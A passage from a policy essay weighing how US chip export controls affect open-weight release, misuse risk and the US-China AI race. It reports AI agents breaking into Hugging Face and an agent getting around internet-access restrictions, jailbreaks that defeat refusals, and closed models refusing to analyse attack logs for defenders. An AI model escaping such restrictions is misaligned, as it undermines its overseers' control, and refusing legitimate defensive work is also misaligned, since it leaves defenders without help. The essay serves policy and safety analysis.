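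Some of the contact has thus moved to venues that China hosts. The same month, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its members. Chip denial probably strengthened Beijing's wish for its own institutions, but China was promoting its own approach to AI governance before most of the controls took effect. The hostility is also selective. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for American laboratories to slow down, the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed the proposal as a bid for profit, and Washington rejected it too. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but refuses to accept that China's own progress is the problem.

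Chip denial affects publication more directly than attendance, because a laboratory that relies on restricted chips has a reason to disclose little. But Chinese laboratories would say little even without this incentive. According to Colville, many withhold details of their internal tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers, while Chinese law requires them to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Some pressure for openness has come from the stock market. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported that the documents Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish before selling shares contained new safety information.

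If the US had never listed Zhipu, the company might have kept closer contact with the Seoul group, and there is some chance it would have published the framework due in February 2025. It probably would not have delayed any release before GLM-5.3, because it had less reason to delay its earlier models.

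## Whether cheaper, downloadable models raise the risk of catastrophic misuse

Critics of open-weight release fear that someone will use a downloaded model to cause harm on a worldwide scale, most likely with a biological weapon or a very large cyberattack. Their argument has four premises:

1. Efficient methods and open weights put dangerous capabilities in more hands.
2. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and nobody can recall the copies.
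3. Some of the people who gain access would use it to cause mass harm.
4. Defenders do not gain enough from the same models to make up for this.

Hardly anyone disputes that the safeguards can be removed or bypassed. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic altered a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and kept most of its ordinary abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results with other models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task and that a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

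The rest of the argument depends on quantities. A rough formula for the expected number of catastrophes a year is

R = N × m × s × (1 − d).

N is the number of people who can use the capability, m is the share of them who would attempt mass harm in a given year, s is the chance that the model makes such an attempt work when it would otherwise fail, and d is the chance that defenders stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people have access, one in a million would try, s is 1% and d is 50%. R is then 0.005, or one catastrophe in 200 years. With a thousand users and the same other values, R would be a thousand times smaller. To offset the growth from a thousand users to a million, defenders would have to stop 99.95% of attempts instead of half. Nobody has good estimates of m or s for any dangerous capability, so informed people can disagree widely about R.

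### Cheaper training compared with open release

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets a given sum buy a stronger model (the performance effect).

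Pilz and colleagues imagine a Capability X that, as efficiency improves, a large company reaches first, a smaller company later and an individual last. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company has a stronger model, which it can use for defence, for example to find software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. This protection fails if performance has a ceiling, because others then catch up, or if attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

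The basic version of their model assumes that people can use only the systems they train themselves. Open release removes that barrier, as the following invented case shows. A dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and an attacker has $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of g every year, the attacker can afford it after

t = ln 100 ÷ ln g years.

| How the attacker gets the capability | Time |
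|---|---|
| Trains it, with costs falling threefold a year | 4.2 years |
| Trains it, with costs falling fourfold a year | 3.3 years |
| Downloads it, with open weights four months behind the frontier | 4 months |

Both rates, threefold and fourfold a year, are realistic. RAND's eight-month halving time for the compute requirement is equivalent to a factor of 2.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and combining the two trends gives a factor of 4.0 a year. Chip denial would have needed an enormous effect on worldwide efficiency to raise the rate from threefold to fourfold. Even that increase would save the attacker in this case only about ten months, compared with nearly four years from open release.

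Ending open release altogether would give the world the four years. A single company that withholds its weights would gain much less time, because a rival may publish a similar model two months later.

Some people who can download a model also can't afford to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, $1 million would rent 64 chips for about 11 months, and newer chips cost more. A small criminal group could pay for that, but most individuals could not. Efficiency therefore affects how many people can use a published model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

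### How far open-weight models trail

The four-month delay in the example comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Other estimates cover only hacking, including one by Lyptus Research that The Decoder reported.

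| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI equates its four-month lag with 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. The estimated lag therefore depends a good deal on how one converts scores into time. The scores are also uncertain. The range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the best open models of April 2026, is 148 to 159, which includes the central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Developers may also tune their models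 to public benchmarks, in which case the real gap is wider.

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology.

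Epoch later estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, but the tests differ too much to tell whether the narrowing stopped. In Anthropic's trial, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about four months older, did so in 56. On that benchmark, the lag was at most a little over four months.

### What people can do with a downloaded hacking model

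The clearest demonstration so far concerns the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users installing it. The fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but working out how to exploit it used to take rare skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

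*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that the model needed between 12 and 48 hours each time. In every case it rediscovered the same unpublished flaw, which let it escape the isolated process in which the browser displays pages, so the six successes are closer to one success repeated. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, closed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome at a cost of about $100,000. Kumari reports that Anthropic got a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to build a Chrome exploit for $20.40, but Anthropic had given it two known flaws to start from, which probably explains the difference.

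Low prices increase the danger, and benchmark scores don't measure this. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For $1 million, an attacker could buy about 12,000 runs with Opus or 840,000 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro gets less far in each run, but criminals who attack thousands of badly defended companies at once may care more about price. In this way, DeepSeek's efficiency adds to the risk of misuse, separately from the publication of its weights.

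Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open-source agent can still call a closed model, so the attackers may not have used downloaded weights.

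None of this is close to a global catastrophe. Stealing files through a browser is a familiar crime, while a worldwide disaster would probably require an attacker to break into many well-defended systems and keep them disabled. On AISI's 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 stalled at about the eleventh step, even though the network had no human defenders or security software that might have stopped it sooner. These results support the claim that open weights spread hacking ability quickly and cheaply much more strongly than they support the claim that anyone could now use that ability to cause mass harm.

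### Biological weapons

A pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill millions after a single release, so the fear of catastrophe is mainly about biology, but the evidence there is much thinner. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) and 7% of the internet group (roughly five) completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

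So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested beginners, and a trained biologist might benefit more from a model that can solve a specific problem. The models it used were from mid-2025. With a lag of about four months, open-weight models would have been about as good by early 2026, and later ones are better. The result therefore offers some reassurance about the models available for download at the start of 2026, but little about those released since.

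In Concordia's tests, guardrails helped V4 Pro most in biology. Downloaded weights come without them, and that loss is more serious in biology than elsewhere. Chip denial also cannot do much about the smallest biological models. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at only 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish that in about three days. Such specialised tools could become more dangerous than chatbots, and no plausible limit on chip sales would keep them from a determined group.

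### Whom withholding delays

Keeping a model closed helps if it delays attackers more than defenders. Daniel Commey sets out the conditions mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. He compares four policies: controlled access through the developer's servers, a head start for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with default safeguards, and publication with very few restrictions. In his analysis, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who cannot get the model look for substitutes, such as a rival's release, stolen weights or access bought through a middleman. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders are spread over many organisations and also have to find substitutes.

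In the model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ. Compared with withholding, publication raises a group's expected capability at a later time t by

ΔC = q × e^(−λt),

where q is the model's usefulness to the group and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. If the model is equally useful to both, publication is worth 0.39q to the adversaries after one year and 0.50q to the defenders. Withholding it would cost the defenders more.

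The result reverses if λ is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. Publication then gives adversaries 3.7 times as much as it gives defenders. Publication can also favour adversaries who find substitutes quickly, if the model is useful enough for attack. Opportunistic attackers may have a λ close to zero, in which case publication gives them nearly all of q.

Commey's central result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. He adds that this does not make publication the better policy. His measure of welfare totals the benefits of access over time, then subtracts the harm from the gap between attackers and defenders, the harm from opportunistic misuse, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. He compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publication with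 safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defenders' head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%.

Those percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose himself, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 32.3% of the time when he widened the ranges and 7.7% when he narrowed them. He acknowledges a deeper limitation for catastrophic misuse. The model assumes how large the loss from a catastrophe would be, so control wins whenever that irreversible loss is set high enough.

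The model still helps explain why hacking and biology may call for different policies. A foreign intelligence service has many ways to get a capable hacking model, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has few. Withholding one hacking model therefore mainly delays defenders, though it also delays petty criminals. In biology, the worst attacker may be a small group with little money and no way to steal weights. Many of the most important defenders are vaccine makers and public health agencies, which a developer could identify and admit to a closed service. Withholding a model would therefore mainly delay attackers, as long as no comparable model can already be downloaded.

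A head start for defenders works only if they finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

with λ the adversaries' rate. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's weights gave vetted security partners two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Commey's baseline has μ at 2.5, and two weeks then give a probability of about 9%. Four months give 50% and a year 70%. The exact numbers depend on his assumptions, but two weeks is too short for most organisations to protect themselves.

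A longer head start can let defenders fix many more bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after Anthropic gave it restricted access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. But fixes also give attackers clues about bugs they can exploit until users update. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight of them.

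### Scrutiny, defence and dependence

Defenders of open weights reply that publication lets outsiders find problems that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. Much of what is known about DeepSeek's safeguards comes from groups that could run the weights themselves, and AISI says some of its safety research requires them. However, a developer can give researchers deep access without giving it to everyone. To show that open release lowers the risk on balance, its defenders would have to show that scrutiny after release prevents more serious harm than the release makes possible, and that vetted researchers could not have provided the same scrutiny beforehand. CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows only that scrutiny is informative.

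A better example of defensive use came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but the closed commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. Commey points out that nobody ran a comparison, so it is unclear how much difference GLM-5.2 made. A closed provider could also set up an emergency service for known responders.

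Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the risk-assessment group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, arguing that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. The figures from Z.ai's own defensive work support him to some extent. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company and Chinese security teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and had publicly disclosed 53 of them at launch. Many of the rest were under embargo to give developers time to write fixes, but finding flaws was clearly much faster than dealing with them. For defensive use to outweigh misuse, defenders would have to install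 protection sooner than attackers adapt, and the gain would have to come from organisations that could not get a closed model. Even strong evidence of this in cybersecurity would be of little use in judging the risk in biology.

Open weights also make the world less dependent on a few suppliers. A hosted model can disappear overnight, a government can order its provider to cut off a country, and an intruder who breaks into the provider may affect all its customers at once. Commey includes such dangers as a possible loss from controlled access. As he raised that loss from the bottom quarter of its range to the top, the share of cases in which controlled access was best fell from 25.8% to 12.7%. This would change whether open weights raise or lower catastrophic risk overall only if dependence could cause a catastrophe about as large as an engineered pandemic and open models would prevent it.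 It is doubtful that the largest open models would. If Kimi K3 needs 64 chips, most people will still use it through a few hosting companies, and a hidden flaw in its weights would affect every host.

### Whether chip denial weakens what laboratories publish

The remaining reply is that if Chinese laboratories publish their models anyway, a shortage of chips makes those models weaker for everyone who downloads them. Test results are consistent with this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, and that it was still well below the best closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but did not catch up with the leading American models.

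Chip denial may slow general progress more than it slows progress in hacking. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and extending only the later stage of training, with more tasks, practice environments and computing power. By the company's own figures, this raised the score on an exploit-building benchmark from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. A laboratory can apparently make a model much better at one dangerous skill without a new large training run. Chip denial also cannot stop anyone from publishing weights that already exist, as Commey notes.

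Even if chip denial does weaken the models, it reduces the risk only if it did not cause their release. Some invented numbers show how the two effects compare. Suppose that with chip denial, open weights reach a dangerous capability four months after the frontier. If Chinese laboratories had all the chips they wanted and still published, it would take one month. If plentiful chips led them to keep their models closed, the world would have to wait 16 months for another developer's open release. Let p be the probability that chip denial caused the laboratories to publish. Chip denial then delays the capability by three months with probability 1 − p and brings it forward by 12 months with probability p. The effects balance when

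3 × (1 − p) = 12 × p,

which gives p = 20%. Above that, chip denial makes the dangerous capability available sooner on average. If another developer would have published after six months instead of 16, the break-even point rises to 60%.

DeepSeek would probably have published its early models even without chip denial, so chip denial probably reduced the risk from them a little. Chip denial is more likely to have caused the start-ups to publish their 2026 models, which are also the ones with serious hacking ability. Whether it raised or lowered the risk from those models depends mostly on how soon somebody outside China would have published an equally capable one.

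## Whether chip denial eases or worsens the race and the chance of agreement

A company that fears being overtaken may train and use a model before it knows how to control it, which could cause a catastrophe even if it never releases the model. Chip denial could reduce this danger by putting the nearest Chinese rival further behind, or increase it by making the United States and China more hostile to each other and less able to agree on limits.

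### The argument from lead time

Most of the case that chip denial lowers risk comes from essays that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published since January 2025. It depends on three premises: chip denial lengthens the American lead, American developers use the lead to work on safety, and a slower rival reaches dangerous capabilities later.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written about a week after R1's release, Amodei argued that chip controls could preserve the American lead. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. Both countries would have such AI if China could get that many chips; otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei thought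 smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but probably not $10 billion, so well-enforced controls could work. He wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, and did not argue that American companies would use the lead to be more careful.

He made that argument in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making a system do what its developers intend. He uses "pacing" to mean giving safety work time to keep up, not halting training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps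 to pace AI development*, he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Others connect the American lead to safety more directly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the lead to allow more time to manage risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in chip denial as well as a safety argument for it.

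How many months chip denial adds to the American lead is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation reduces that by about half. The remaining six or seven months match the lag that Epoch AI measured.

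Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so the lead depends on how many doublings of compute separate the two sides. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a lead of 13 months before distillation works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. American companies also have more money, so the ratio might still have been 4 without chip denial, and the lead before distillation would then have been 6.5 months. If distillation halves the lead in both cases, chip denial has added a little over three months. Nobody knows what the ratio would have been, but chip denial has plausibly added months rather than years.

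A delay of a few months still has some value, because defenders can use it to prepare if they know what is coming. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* advises readers to expect that whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI will come from China about six months later.

However, the whole American lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, so chip denial alone does not provide enough time. ChinaTalk puts the lead at nine months, after adding two months to Epoch's figure because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. It estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months without distillation and the other ways in which Chinese laboratories benefit from following.

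Slowing down may reduce the American lead by less than it seems. If American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage over Chinese laboratories would fall from 16 times as much compute to 8 times, and they would lose about three months of their lead, not counting any effect on distillation. If they instead held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own and stay ahead. But holding back a release does not stop capabilities from growing as quickly inside the company, where its agents could already cause harm, as OpenAI's did.

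Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that such leads last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a gap in test scores can shrink just because both sides approach the maximum, so a lag in months is a better measure. Abiri is also arguing mainly against the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win, and a government can withhold chips without doing that.

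### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

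A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that at 1 − e. Cutting corners does not pay as long as

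s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

Chip denial can change both numbers, as these invented values show.

| Case | Gap Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip denial | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
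| Denial widens the gap only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Denial also raises enmity slightly | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Denial also doubles enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

In the first case, a follower that cut corners would have a safety level of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Holding back is worth 0.5 × 0.6, also 0.3, so the follower has no reason to cut corners. Chip denial lowers the risk if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Whether it does so depends heavily on how hostile the two sides already were. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, so if it was already 0.8, it could rise by only a quarter, and any larger proportional increase in the gap would make the race safer.

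The model also includes the importance of capability, μ. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, differences in skill and resources matter more than what a team can gain by skipping precautions. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% when μ equals enmity, e, 42% when μ is twice e, and 23% when it is four times e. Doubling μ therefore reduces the risk as much as halving e. If progress depends mostly on chips, as Amodei believes, and most safety tests need few of them, μ may be fairly large. But tests also need staff and take weeks, so a company that skips them still gains time.

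Surprisingly, risk in the model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is then 50% instead of 67%. The secrecy that chip denial seems to encourage might therefore make the race a little safer. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust-building. Laboratories that publish their weights reveal their rough progress anyway.

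### Which rival the leader fears

In the model, the gap that matters is between first and second place. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a frontier dominated by two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If those two are a month apart, chip denial that pushes the best Chinese laboratory from six months behind to nine does not widen the leader's margin over its closest rival.

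Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams dislike each other equally. Without that assumption, the same derivation applies to each rival separately, and the rival with the smallest ratio of gap to enmity limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, a ratio of 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.8, a ratio of 0.375. The Chinese rival then sets the limit even though it is further behind, so chip denial that widens its gap improves safety. If the Chinese rival's enmity were 0.5 instead, its ratio would be 0.6, the American rival would set the limit, and chip denial would not improve safety.

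Chip denial should therefore help more if American companies first agree among themselves. Amodei proposes such coordination, which would need a waiver from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

The model also assumes that there is only one winner and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a laboratory six months behind could still lose control of a dangerous system once it developed one. Even if chip denial made American companies more careful, it would reduce the overall risk only if it did not make Chinese companies much less careful.

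### How American developers used their lead

In the model, the leader turns its whole advantage into safety. The conduct of American companies in 2026 supports a much weaker claim.

In February, Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence that a lead can affect a developer's decisions. But the competitor may well be American, and chip denial would then do little to create the lead required for a pause.

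In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models use tools. These decisions must have slowed its work, but they followed accidents, and nothing suggests that OpenAI made them because it felt safely ahead of China. A smaller lead might still have made it less willing to stop. The two-week pause in August was equal to about a fourteenth of a lead of six and a half months.

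The clearest case of a company using its lead for safety is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which gave Mozilla and others time to fix software before comparable models became widely available. Amodei (2026), describing his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In the same essay, he proposes laws limiting how fast AI may improve itself, which suggests he does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

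The US government has shown less interest in using the lead for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow AI, arguing that the United States must not lose its advantage over China and that "whoever wins AI wins". According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei wants to use roughly the same lead for safety.

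Despite this, the premise could still be true, since a government that fears losing a short lead might relax if it had a long one. But no one has said how long a lead would be enough. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei himself wants the lead to be "as large as possible". A country that followed that advice literally would never consider its lead large enough to give up any of it.

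In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they do not call for a slowdown now. If they are right about their employers, a longer lead over China would relieve only part of that pressure, because the companies would still be competing with each other.

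### Whether Chinese laboratories hurry because they are behind

American laboratories often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, according to ChinaTalk. This fits the idea that being behind makes developers careless. If so, chip denial could make Chinese releases more dangerous if it puts the laboratories further behind.

Chinese developers have other reasons to hurry. A Chinese model that matches last spring's American one loses much of its commercial value if the company waits until autumn to release it. Chinese developers also need the income. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Both pressures would exist without export controls, but a chip shortage makes them worse.

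Conduct in late 2026 counts against a simple link between chip shortages and weaker safety practices. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for security reviews, and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment and published conditions for its strongest releases, while both were still behind US labs and short of chips. DeepSeek had released R1 with very weak safeguards in January 2025, although it had trained its models on chips almost as good as the H100. A lab can also release a model quickly and still test it, because a basic set of tests takes only hours.

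Theory does not settle the matter either. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower that is far enough behind has no reason to cut corners, because winning would require too much risk. The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its inputs are the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one possible outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up.

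According to the newspaper, that outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply falls. A chip shortage can slow the follower's sprint, but it does not remove the desire to sprint. The danger may therefore be greatest if the United States pauses while China sees a chance to overtake and has not been persuaded of the risk. Evidence about accidents, particularly from American companies that have had them, would do more to change that judgement than another restriction.

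### Hostility and the dialogue with Beijing

Chip denial may also make Chinese officials distrust the people who warn about AI. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei asked for caution and tighter chip controls in the same essay, which made it easier for Beijing to dismiss his call for caution as an excuse for the controls, though it might have done so anyway.

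Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes. In the race model's terms, he wants to widen the gap without raising enmity. A government could try this by withholding chips quietly and keeping up scientific contact. But it is doubtful how well this would work, since Graylin's Chinese contacts said their main grievance was the controls themselves, not just the language around them.

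Even so, the hostility has not stopped the two governments from talking about AI. They held a first dialogue in 2024, and the former State Department official Daniel Remler took part, according to NDTV. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Both dialogues came after chip denial began, so the controls do not rule out such talks.

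A channel for reporting incidents requires little of either country. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's agents attacked the other's networks, and neither would have to train models more slowly. Trade may also explain the talks better than trust does. In 2025 China guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. Chip denial has reduced one kind of dependence between the countries, but other kinds still give each a reason to keep negotiating.

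The rule on rented compute came out on 15 November, about seven weeks after the White House announcement. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and did not offer to relax it in return for anything. A restriction is useful in bargaining only if the other side can do something to have it lifted. This one may become useful later if the US offers to relax it in return for concessions.

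Chinese companies reacted badly to the rule. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, said that the rule and the American measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. His online post about the "darkest hour" of China's AI models circulated widely before it was taken down. He described the mood as worried but not yet depressed. Companies that only build applications on existing models felt little effect. These reactions concern business, so they are weak evidence about Beijing's willingness to negotiate over safety.

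A slowdown would be much harder to agree on than an incident channel. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A mutual pause that stopped both countries where they stand would do that. The larger the American lead, the more China would lose by accepting such a pause, and the more the United States would give up by letting China catch up before pausing.

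Chip denial also makes the lack of a deal worse for China, which may then fall further behind. This is how Fist and colleagues expect a longer lead to give Washington leverage. Whether chip denial brings agreement closer depends on the terms. China would have reason to accept a limit on both sides in exchange for more chips, if it believed the United States would keep its word. It would have little reason to accept the same limit if the chip controls stayed in place, as they would under the proposal in Amodei's November essay to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

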